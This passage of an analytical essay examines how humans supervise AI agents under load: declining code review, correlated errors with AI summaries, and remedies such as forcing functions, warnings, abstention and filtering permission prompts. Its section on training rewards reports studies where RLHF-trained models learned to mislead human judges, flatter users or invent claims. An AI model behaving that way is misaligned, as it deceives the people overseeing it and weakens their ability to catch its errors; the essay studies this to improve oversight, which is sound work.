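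One objection they consider is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt, and there are signs that they do. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. Someone who ignores the prompts and steps in when the work looks wrong may be supervising better than someone who approves each command.

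Supervisors can also get worse while the whole arrangement gets safer. Suppose an early agent proposes 100 dangerous commands in 10,000, and an alert supervisor catches half of them, so 50 go through. A better agent proposes only 10, and a supervisor who has stopped paying attention catches 13.6% of them, so fewer than nine go through. Bainbridge's irony remains, since the human now contributes very little, but most people would prefer the second arrangement. That could change if the remaining mistakes were much more serious.

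### Twice the code and less review

If declining attention did a lot of harm, the harm might show up where people review large amounts of AI-written code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of output with AI, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes between January 2024 and April 2026. The average developer went from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly.

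Human review thinned out over the same period:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment, so silent approvals accounted for most of the extra work.

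*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in open-source software, where human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code have fallen to about half their early-2024 level. Comments fell even on changes with no trace of AI, so growing trust in AI can't be the only cause, and reviewers may just have too much to read.

The result from He and colleagues is good evidence that less human attention doesn't soon lead to a large increase in bad code. It is weaker evidence that human attention wasn't needed, because the AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, and the study can't show what would have happened without them. A company also undoes only the mistakes that somebody notices, and fewer people were looking. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss many defects and outages, as well as code that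 is hard to maintain, and they regard the company as an unusually favourable case.

Approving a finished code change also differs from answering a permission prompt. A company can usually undo a bad change, but it may be unable to recover a deleted database or a leaked password. And rare disasters would barely affect the share of changes that undo earlier work. If one change in 10,000 caused a disaster, the company's 196,212 changes would have included about 20 of them. Undoing all 20 would have raised that share by only about 0.01 percentage points.

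## How supervising an AI differs from taking financial advice

Someone who has approved thousands of harmless commands is in a different position from an investor who hears a recommendation once a year. Six differences seem most likely to decide whether a result from finance carries over:

| Feature | Advised investor | Supervisor of an AI | Likely effect on the supervisor's deference | Direct tests |
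|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | Common in experiments, less so in real life | Rare | More | Several |
| Bad recommendations | Fairly common | Often very rare | More | Many in visual search, few with AI agents |
| Information to read | Partly independent of the adviser | Often written by the AI | More, some of it sensible | Hardly any |
| Feedback | Slow and noisy | Fast for visible failures, slow or absent for hidden ones | Depends on which failures show | Yes |
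| Loss and blame | The investor loses the money | Other people often bear the loss | More, unless approving brings blame | Yes for loss, hardly any for blame |
| Adviser's reward | Often sales | Often human approval during training | More, including towards wrong outputs | Partly |

### Forming a view first

Participants in judge-advisor experiments give their own answer before they see the advice. Supervisors seldom commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so they will probably defer more. The results of Swaroop's alien puzzles are consistent with this.

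People who have already formed a view can be hard to move, whether the AI is right or wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and could revise their ratings after seeing an AI's. They revised 17% of ratings where the AI was right and 21% where the researchers had planted an error. They still noticed many of the errors, and the share they noticed rose from 29% for errors of two points to 55% for errors of four points.

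Advice can also stop people from admitting they have no view. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people declined to judge about 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. This matters for oversight because a supervisor who can't tell whether a command is safe should say so.

### Rare mistakes

In most finance experiments, including the one with the fund-choice chatbot, bad advice is common. They show how people treat an adviser who is often wrong, but provide little evidence about how people treat one who is wrong once in a thousand cases. Research on how people search for rare targets suggests that supervisors will miss a larger share of mistakes when mistakes are rare.

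Adding reviewers may not help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), annotators missed more targets when targets were rarer. In one condition, where 10% of items were targets, they missed more than half of the targets, and pooling more people's judgements didn't reduce the misses. This is because when reviewers judge independently and each is more likely than not to miss a target, a majority vote is even more likely to miss it. For example, if three reviewers each miss a target 55% of the time, the majority misses it 57% of the time.

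### Who writes what the supervisor reads

A second opinion is useful because its errors partly cancel those of the first. Suppose a supervisor and an AI each estimate something with a typical error of 10, and the supervisor averages the two estimates. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the typical error of the average is

10 × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

| Correlation between the errors | Typical error of the average |
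|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 8.7 |
| 0.8 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 10.0 |

Averaging the two estimates removes almost a third of the error if their errors are unrelated, but only a twentieth if the errors correlate at 0.8. The correlation is probably near 0.8 when a supervisor knows the case only through the AI's summary, because whatever the AI misread or left out will distort both estimates. Adding more readers of the same summary hardly helps. If ten people's errors all correlate at 0.8, the average of their estimates still has a typical error of 9.1, compared with 3.2 if their errors were unrelated.

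Loss of independence also changes how much deference is sensible. With correlated errors, the best weight on the advice becomes

w = (s_j² − ρ s_j s_a) / (s_j² + s_a² − 2ρ s_j s_a)

where s_j is the supervisor's typical error and s_a the AI's. If these are 10 and 5, the best weight is 0.8 when the errors are unrelated and exactly 1 when they correlate at 0.5. Beyond that point, the supervisor can't improve on the AI by mixing in their own estimate. In general, a less accurate supervisor's estimate helps only while

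ρ < s_a / s_j

So a supervisor who reads only the summary may be right to follow the AI's recommendation every time. The arrangement is at fault, because it employs a person to check the AI without giving them the means to do so.

Reviewers also have trouble noticing what an AI leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted factual errors and about the same share of the omissions.

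Investors also read documents their advisers wrote, but they can usually look up a price or a fee elsewhere. Experiments that vary how much of a supervisor's information comes from the AI are hard to find, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Advice from several AIs at once

One way to restore independence is to ask more than one AI. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 348 people in two studies. In the first, 260 people judged 50 cases each, with advice from one, three or five AIs. Depending on their group, they predicted whether somebody earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet a partner again. The AIs were simple statistical models, each right in 70% of cases, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

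Accuracy was slightly higher with three AIs than with one on two tasks. Average accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on the dating task was 68% with three and 64% with one. There was no significant difference on the reoffending task. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

The number of AIs made little difference to most measures of reliance, but agreement between them mattered a great deal. With three AIs:

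| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AIs' answer, all three agreed | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Switched to the majority's answer, one dissented | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Kept a right answer, all three were wrong | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| Kept a right answer, two of the three were wrong | 60% | 75% | 65% |

*The first two rows cover cases where the person's first answer differed from the majority's.*

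Following a unanimous panel was mostly sensible, because unanimous panels were more accurate. If the three AIs had made unrelated mistakes, their majority would have been right 78% of the time, and the majority of a five-AI panel would have been right 84% of the time. But these AIs had learned from the same data, so they probably shared some mistakes. When AIs share mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and people can't easily tell how much weaker.

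Tsuchiya and Baba attribute part of the effect to pressure to conform, but participants reported little of it. Their average ratings of pressure from the AI were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, with no significant difference between one AI and five. Those who felt more pressure switched more often in only one of the nine groups, which could easily be chance. Some participants wrote that a majority of AIs made them feel they had to go along, but others described counting votes, which could explain most of the results without social pressure. The researchers also tried giving the AIs faces, names and a chatty tone with 88 more people, but this changed neither accuracy nor reliance.

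### How soon mistakes show

People can adjust to a bad adviser only if they find out that the advice was bad. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss five reasoning questions with an AI that the researchers had instructed to argue for a given answer. In the third of their four experiments, with 420 students, the AI was either right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all of them. On the fifth, it always argued against an answer that the student had got right and was very sure of. Some students received only a one-line hint, but among those who had a conversation, these shares gave up the right answer:

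| | AI right so far | AI wrong so far |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Did not learn it | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was at least as persuasive as one that had been right four times, though the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance. The AI was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, and newer models may well be more persuasive.

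The first column is more worrying for supervisors. Students who had seen the AI proved right were much more likely to follow its first mistake than students who hadn't. So prompt feedback protects people from an adviser that is usually wrong, but may make them more vulnerable to the rare mistakes of one that is usually right. Jones and colleagues' first two experiments don't show this clearly because they ended with questions people were unsure about. On those questions, the AI with a good record persuaded about nine in ten people, with or without feedback.

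Supervisors often get prompt feedback only on visible failures, such as a program that crashes. They can therefore learn that an agent's visible mistakes are rare without learning anything about its hidden ones. Investors, by contrast, eventually see a return but can't tell how much of it was luck.

### Who bears the loss and the blame

An investor who follows bad advice loses their own money, but when a supervisor approves an AI's bad action, the loss often falls on an employer, a customer or a patient. Under the checking rule, someone with less to lose has less reason to check, so supervisors can be expected to defer more than investors do.

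Experiments with small payments support this. In the study of people's willingness to say "I don't know", offering money for accuracy raised the share of people with AI advice who declined to judge from 1% to 7%. That was still far below the 35% among people with neither advice nor payment. Offering money also made people more willing to override the AI, which improved their accuracy.

Fear of blame could make supervisors more or less likely to defer to an AI, depending on what their institution punishes. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about tools that predict reoffending. Many didn't think the tools were particularly reliable but preferred to use them because doing so reduced their own professional risk. The paper also describes doctors who risk gaining a reputation for overprescribing, or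 even losing their licence, if they depart from a prescribing system's recommendations. Investors who pay an adviser so that they have someone to blame have a similar motive, but they still bear the loss if the advice is bad, whereas a supervisor who defers to an AI may avoid both the blame and the loss.

An experiment could test this fairly easily by punishing wrong approvals in one group and wrong refusals in another, but none of those described here did.

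### What the adviser was rewarded for

A financial adviser on commission earns more by persuading clients to buy. An AI model earns nothing, but its training can also reward persuasion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they think is better. A second model learns to predict their choices and uses those predictions to score new answers. Training then makes the first model more likely to produce answers that score well. If a wrong answer looks right to a rater in a hurry, training rewards it as if it were right.

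Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how training can amplify a bias among raters. They focus on sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's false belief, but the same mathematics covers other faults. In their idealised version of training, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × exp(β × score)

where β measures how hard the training pushes. Suppose a model gives a polished wrong answer 20% of the time and a plain right answer the rest of the time, and raters prefer the polished one in 60% of comparisons. The usual scoring method turns that preference into a score gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4), so training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by (0.6 / 0.4)^β. With β at 1, wrong answers rise from 20% to 27%. With β at 5, they rise to 65%. If the raters had preferred the right answer by the same margin,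 the same training would have cut wrong answers to about 3%. A little more time per comparison could therefore matter a lot, if it changes which answer raters prefer.

The best-known test with human readers is now mainly of historical interest, because it used small models that are long out of date. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge a model's outputs from before and after such training. Thirty-five readers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge a computer program. Training barely improved the outputs, but people became worse at judging them:

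| Task and source of the reward | All judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passage, general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Passage, judgements on this task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Program, two easy tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The readers kept trying, using the full three minutes on passages both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540). But everyone worked under a time limit, so the study can't show how much time pressure contributed. Wen and colleagues also based the reward for programs on the two easiest tests, as a stand-in for human judgment, because their students mostly checked programs with simple tests of their own.

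In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious faults in Wen's study. The training software had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the model that scored the answers saw no passage at all. When they fixed these problems and used a newer model, training on general preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the model was learning to fool the scorer. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests with people. They also accept that training on human feedback creates some incentive to mislead. Wen's figures are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, though they may be more informative about cases where the judge can't see the source, as when a supervisor reads only the AI's summary.

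In two other studies, models made more false or unsupported claims after training that rewarded them for pleasing or persuading people. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined a shopping assistant before and after training for users' immediate satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it said that the product did 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, the figure rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a model rewarded only for changing a listener's beliefs went from about one invented claim per game to more than six. Both studies used small models and a deliberately narrow reward, so commercial models probably behave better.

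User ratings are a poor substitute for accuracy even without any training. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave each of about 400 people one of several versions of the same assistant. On a truthfulness test in which a user kept pushing for a wrong answer, a version told to put accuracy before agreement was correct 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version. But people rated it less respectful, less satisfying and less trustworthy than the ordinary one.

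Commission biases a financial adviser towards particular products, so an investor who knows about it can at least guess which way the advice leans. Training an AI on human approval instead favours answers the reader is inclined to accept, including those that repeat the reader's own mistakes. Developers can avoid part of the problem by rewarding results that a computer can check, such as code that passes its tests. But this depends on the quality of the tests, and there is no such test for a summary written for a human reader.

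### Mental shortcuts and excess trust

Researchers disagree about why people follow automated systems that are wrong, and the expected effect of information load depends on the explanation. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two accounts. In one, automation bias is a mental shortcut, and people use the system's output to avoid the work of looking for evidence. In the other, people trust the system too much and may follow it even after seeing evidence against it.

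In terms of the checking rule, the shortcut account is mainly about the time and effort checking takes, while the excess-trust account is about people underestimating how often the system is wrong. If shortcuts are the problem, people under load should look at less evidence and follow more wrong outputs, and extra time should help. If excess trust is the problem, load should matter less, because people who trust the system over what they see themselves will do so even when they have time to check. Seeing the system fail should help them more than a lighter load would.

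Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues that found evidence of excess trust in AI advice. Participants decided whether to cooperate with another player after seeing that player's record. Among those who had judged the player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when advised to cooperate by what was labelled as an AI. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. These participants had already looked at the record and formed a judgment, so the result can't be explained by people following advice instead of looking at the evidence.

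Skitka's research suggests that each account may be right under different conditions. When the relevant information was easy to see, people's belief that computers are superior strongly predicted whether they followed a wrong recommendation. When the information was harder to find, that belief mattered much less than attention and effort. Load should therefore do the most harm when checking means opening a file or searching a record, as it often does with permission prompts.

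Jovchevski and colleagues count the pathologists who gave up a right estimate for a wrong prediction as cases of excess trust. This seems hasty, because a pathologist who is right 80% of the time would do better to follow a system that is right 90% of the time, and would then sometimes give up a right answer. They reply that trust should match the system's real reliability, whatever the person's confidence. That is reasonable, but a single bad outcome can't show a mismatch. They also don't count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias, which may be fair to an overworked supervisor but doesn't reduce the damage.

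An effect of load would not settle whether people are taking a shortcut or trusting the system too much. Someone who slightly underestimates the system's error rate may still check when checking takes little effort but stop as soon as it takes more, so excess trust can make people more sensitive to load. Researchers would learn more by recording whether people open the evidence before they approve. If load makes them stop opening it, that supports the shortcut account. If they open it and approve anyway, excess trust is more likely, although they may also have misunderstood it.

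### Differences of degree

Arguably, none of these differences is specific to AI. Investors also make repeated decisions, and many wait years to learn whether the advice was good. Jones and colleagues themselves give financial advice as an example of delayed feedback. Investors often rely on reports that the adviser wrote, and an investor who consults three advisers gains little if all three have read the same research note.

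People also seem to give similar weight to advice from human experts and from AI once they have made their own estimate. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, the fitted weight was 0.55 for a human expert, 0.55 for a personal AI and 0.65 for a company's AI, with wide, overlapping uncertainty ranges. AI may have more of an advantage in conversation. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, an AI persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for other participants, though these were not experts.

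The reply is largely right, which is a reason to compare situations by their features rather than by whether the adviser is an AI. A retired investor who approves an adviser's trades every week after reading only the adviser's own report is much like a supervisor. Someone who asks a chatbot one question about a mortgage is more like an investor taking advice.

But differences of degree can change the answer. When the supervisor's typical error is 10 and the AI's is 5, the supervisor's own estimate improves the result if their errors correlate at 0.4, but not at 0.6. Similarly, someone whose adviser is wrong once in ten cases soon sees enough mistakes to learn to recognise them, but someone whose adviser is wrong once in a thousand may not.

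Scale may be the hardest difference to dismiss. A thousand supervisors of the same model may all meet the same flaw in the same week, whereas a thousand investors with a thousand advisers will make partly unrelated mistakes. A large bank that gives every client the same advice creates a similar risk, but its clients can ask another bank, while supervisors usually have to work with the model their employer has bought.

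## What reduces over-reliance under load

Supervisors seldom choose their AI, but whoever deploys it can change how it presents recommendations, what supervisors learn about its mistakes and how many decisions they face. In the checking rule (check when p × q × L > c), load mostly raises c, the effort a check takes, or lowers q, the chance that a check finds the mistake. So the most direct remedies make checking easier or leave fewer things to check. Others try to offset the load by convincing supervisors that mistakes are likely (a higher p) or that they matter (a higher L).

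Very few experiments on these remedies varied how busy people were. Most show only what happens when people have enough time and one thing to think about.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing functions are design features that stop people from accepting a recommendation straight away. For example, the software might show the recommendation only after the person has answered, or only after a delay. These features make people put effort into the case whether or not they would have chosen to, but they don't reduce the effort that checking takes.

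*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that cognitive forcing designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a 373-person experiment on predicting violence by psychiatric patients. In that experiment, three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

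Answering before seeing the AI's advice is the only remedy here that has been tested directly under time pressure. When Swaroop and colleagues timed people on alien puzzles, those who answered first over-relied less than those who saw the advice with the puzzle. But they took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, which would add about 47 minutes a day for someone handling 200 requests. Answering first is also hard to apply to an AI agent, because the supervisor would have to work out what command the agent should run before seeing the one it proposes.

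Ghosh and colleagues tried a lighter version on AI-written plans, which are closer to what agents produce. They had 214 people review plans and drafts for five writing tasks, and three of the plans contained a planted error. Before giving their verdict, some people answered questions about what each step of the plan assumed, some answered questions about what would happen if a key step changed, some answered both kinds, and some answered neither.

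Over-reliance was lowest with the questions about assumptions and highest with the what-if questions, and that difference was statistically significant. But neither group differed significantly from the people who had no questions, so the experiment doesn't show that either kind of question is better than none. In a second analysis, which adjusted for people's thinking styles and experience with AI, the odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group were less than half those in the group without questions, which is hard to reconcile with the raw results. The questions had no detectable effect on how often people wrongly rejected a sound plan.

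People rated the what-if questions as more helpful, although these questions were associated with the most over-reliance. A company that chose between such designs by asking its staff could easily pick the wrong one.

### Making checks cheaper

Explanations can make people accept wrong recommendations as well as right ones. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found across five studies with 731 people that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

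The checking rule predicts this. When time pressure has made a check not worth doing, an explanation that makes the check easier can make it worthwhile again. For a request to delete a folder, the explanation could list the files and show when somebody last opened each one. Merely stating that the folder holds only temporary files doesn't make the check easier, because the supervisor still has to open the folder to confirm this.

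Splitting the advice into parts might also make it easier to check. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Everyone saw photographs, technical details and an overall verdict from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some also saw one AI verdict based on the photographs and another based on the technical details. Some saw short explanations.

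| What the researchers added | Followed right advice, without and with it | Overruled wrong advice, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 69.9%, 74.6% | 40.0%, 37.7% |
| Separate verdicts | 69.8%, 74.7% | 41.9%, 35.8% |
| Separate verdicts, when they agreed | 70.8%, 80.0% | 37.5%, 25.0% |
| Separate verdicts, when they disagreed | 68.8%, 69.4% | 46.2%, 46.7% |

The explanations and the separate verdicts both made people follow right advice more often, but neither helped them catch wrong advice. The separate verdicts made them worse at catching it, while the small drop with explanations could be chance. The explanations described how the AI had reached its verdict but gave people no new facts about the car, so they probably did little to make the verdict easier to check.

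Whether the separate verdicts are an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Out of 100 cars, the AI was right about 75 and wrong about 25. Showing the verdicts led to about 3.7 fewer needless overrides and 1.5 more missed mistakes, so people got roughly two more cars right, though that gain could be due to chance. They would have done even better by copying the AI every time, since the most accurate group was right only 66.9% of the time. But if a missed mistake is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as a needless override, as it usually is for someone whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes, the separate verdicts did more harm than good.

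The harm came entirely from cases where the two verdicts agreed. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether its verdicts agreed or not, so agreement wasn't evidence that it was right. People couldn't have known this and could reasonably suppose that two verdicts were better than one, but both came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. In other systems, disagreement between the parts may well signal a problem. The researchers suggest showing the parts only when they disagree and telling people what the disagreement means, but they haven't tested this.

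The experiment also gives some indirect evidence about delays. The software kept participants on each car for at least 20 seconds, and they still followed about 61% of the wrong advice. No group could move on sooner, so the delay may have helped, but it clearly wasn't enough to prevent over-reliance. The study didn't vary load.

### Warnings about AI error

A warning takes a few seconds to read and doesn't change the work of checking the AI's recommendation. If a warning reduces over-reliance, it does so by raising people's estimate of how often the AI is wrong.

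In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments. Participants played doctors and sorted tissue images by whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and got ten wrong, all with the same narrow majority of 60% to 40%. Participants then sorted another 25 samples without the AI. The table shows how often they misclassified the kind of sample that the AI had got wrong.

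| Experiment and message | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% of the recommendations are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% of the recommendations are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: no message about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning that AI can be biased and wrong | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
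| 3: general warning, no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

*The messages are paraphrased, and the figures for experiment 2 average two groups.*

In the first experiment, telling people that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong reduced their mistakes compared with telling them nothing, at least in the second half of the recommendations. Saying that 80% were correct, which is the same information, didn't clearly help. In the second experiment, a general warning was enough to reduce mistakes.

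The third experiment, with 243 people, tested the general warning again and found almost no benefit while the AI was on. Both groups with the AI made about eight times as many errors on these samples as people who never had it. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still protected people afterwards, because the unwarned group still differed significantly from the group without AI and the warned group no longer did. That comparison is faulty because it doesn't test the warned group against the unwarned group, and the two did not differ significantly when compared directly.

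The warnings did no visible harm when the AI was right, as people in every group made few mistakes on those samples. But the samples were easy enough that people had little need for the AI's advice. Discouraging people from following an AI that is much better at the task than they are would be riskier.

Ignorance of the AI's mistakes doesn't seem to have been the main problem. In the first experiment, people who had received no information guessed that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%. In the third, over 80% of people in each group with the AI said they had noticed errors. They knew the AI made mistakes and often followed its wrong recommendations anyway, on a task that people without AI could do almost perfectly. Nobody was under time pressure or had a second task.

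### Reminding people that they are responsible

Telling people that the decision is theirs should raise L, the loss they expect from getting it wrong. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, compared this with a warning about errors. For each of two jobs, 93 people, most of them students, had up to ten minutes to choose the best five of ten applicants using ratings from a supposed AI. Each time, the ratings were too high for two applicants and too low for a third, and people could find these mistakes only by opening the applicants' details.

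One group received basic instructions. Another also learned that similar systems make errors and that participants should check the ratings. A third read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their choices afterwards.

| | Basic instructions | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
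| Right applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of their decisions (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warned group checked more on some measures, but didn't choose significantly better applicants for either job. They rated their own decisions significantly higher than people with basic instructions did. This is worrying if a warning makes supervisors more confident without making them more accurate. The responsibility message changed neither checking nor choices, even though that group reported feeling more responsible.

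The test had little room to show improvement, because people with only basic instructions already chose more than four of the five right applicants on average. Kupfer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Skitka and others in which people checked more and made better decisions when the experimenters held them responsible for their overall performance. Knowing that someone will measure the result may matter more than reading a paragraph about the law, particularly for students who will never meet the applicants. Everyone in the Kupfer study had the same ten-minute limit, so it can't show how either message works under greater time pressure.

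Some people saw one overall score for each applicant, and others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those who saw three ratings spent 75 seconds longer on the overview page for the first job, but didn't look at more of the details or choose better applicants. Here too, splitting the advice didn't help people find the mistakes.

### Advice only some of the time

Even a good recommendation takes some effort to deal with. A system could save people that effort by giving no advice when it is unsure, which researchers call abstention. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how people react to abstention in an experiment where 455 participants answered eight questions about personal finance. For about half of them, the AI gave no advice on two of the first six questions. These participants had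 read that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, but the researchers picked the two questions at random. Everyone received advice on the last two questions.

The effect depended on how much people thought they knew about finance:

| | Always advised | AI sometimes silent |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% by self-rated expertise: accepted advice on the last two questions | 38.2% | 53.3% |
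| Everyone else: accepted advice on the last two questions | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Top 30%: mental burden (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Everyone else: mental burden (1 to 5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The silent periods made the task feel less mentally demanding for self-rated experts and largely stopped them from losing patience with the advice. Other people found the task no less demanding, and they accepted advice slightly less often, though that could be due to chance. The effects depended on how much people thought they knew, while their actual accuracy made no detectable difference.

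Wolczynski and colleagues think experts accepted more advice because they felt less burdened. But they estimate that the lighter burden accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the increase, and they measured burden after the task, so most of the effect needs another explanation.

The result is good evidence that abstention can reduce under-reliance among people who think they are experts. The AI's advice was never wrong, however, so the experiment could not measure over-reliance. If a lighter burden also makes people accept wrong advice more readily, the same design could do harm.

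In a real system, abstention would also change the error rate of the advice. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and can identify 100 doubtful ones that include 30 of its mistakes. If it withholds those 100, only 20 of the remaining 900 are wrong, or 2.2% instead of 5%. But the supervisor then has to decide the 100 doubtful cases without advice. Research on rare targets also suggests that people would miss a larger share of the remaining mistakes because they are rarer.

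### "Look here" and "do this"

An AI can also point out which decisions need attention and leave them to the person. *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of help with direct recommendations in a study of about 300 chess players, 36 of whom held master titles. At critical moments in some games, the AI revealed the best move (an action signal). In other games it only marked the moment as critical (an attention signal), and in some it gave no help.

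Both signals were better than no help. The action signal improved the immediate move more, but players then made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed. The attention signal improved later moves as well as the immediate one. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of an action signal from an attention signal, while weaker players benefited less from it.

This seems promising for supervisors, who must be ready when the AI gives no warning. But an attention signal helps only people who can work out the answer themselves, and doing so takes time. Poulidis and colleagues suggest, but did not test, using action signals when people are in a hurry or mentally tired, provided that the AI is reliable. If they are right, attention signals are least useful under load, when over-reliance is most likely to be a problem.

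The signals in the chess games were also highly accurate, so the study doesn't show how inaccurate ones would affect players. An attention signal can't lead anyone to a wrong move by recommending it, but a supervisor who learns to look only where the AI points may miss whatever it doesn't flag, as Skitka's students often did.

### Fewer decisions

If a supervisor can't read 10,000 requests properly, the system can send fewer, for example by asking for approval of a whole plan instead of each command. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, though not necessarily because they check plans more carefully. If approving a plan covers everything that follows, nobody will see a dangerous command that comes up along the way.

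A filter is another possibility. Take the earlier invented example of 10,000 commands, 10 of them dangerous. Suppose an automated check sends the supervisor only the 200 that look riskiest, and these include 8 of the dangerous ones:

| What the supervisor reads | Share of dangerous commands caught among those read | Dangerous commands that go through |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 13.6% | 8.6 |
| The riskiest 200 | 13.6% | 8.9 |
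| The riskiest 200 | 60% | 5.2 |
| A random 500 | 100% | 9.5 |

The filter lets two dangerous commands through unseen, so it makes things slightly worse if the supervisor pays no more attention than before. But the supervisor has to catch only 17% of the dangerous commands among the 200 for the filter to break even. There is good reason to expect more than that, because one in 25 commands is now dangerous instead of one in 1,000, and the supervisor could spend two minutes on each of the 200 and finish in less than seven hours, a third of the time it takes to skim all 10,000. The 60% in the table may be too optimistic, because people achieved it in Yan's experiment, where more than a third of the requests were bad.

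The last row shows why spot checks are a poor way to stop rare disasters. Even a perfect reader of a random 5% would catch an average of only 0.5 dangerous commands. Sampling is better for estimating how often the AI is wrong. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake, a careful reader needs a sample of about 3/p cases, where p is the true rate of mistakes. That is 60 cases if the AI is wrong 5% of the time, but 3,000 if it is wrong once in 1,000. Sampling therefore suits frequent mistakes that somebody can correct afterwards.

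The default outcome when the supervisor does nothing also matters. Overloaded investors often end up with whatever default they are offered, and an overloaded supervisor probably will too. Approving by default lets every unread command through, while refusing by default stops harmless work. By the earlier formula, refusing an unread command is worthwhile only if a dangerous one would do more than 999 times as much harm as a needless refusal. Among the 200 commands that the filter picked out, that threshold falls to 24 times. So it could make sense to refuse unread commands from this risky group and let the rest run.

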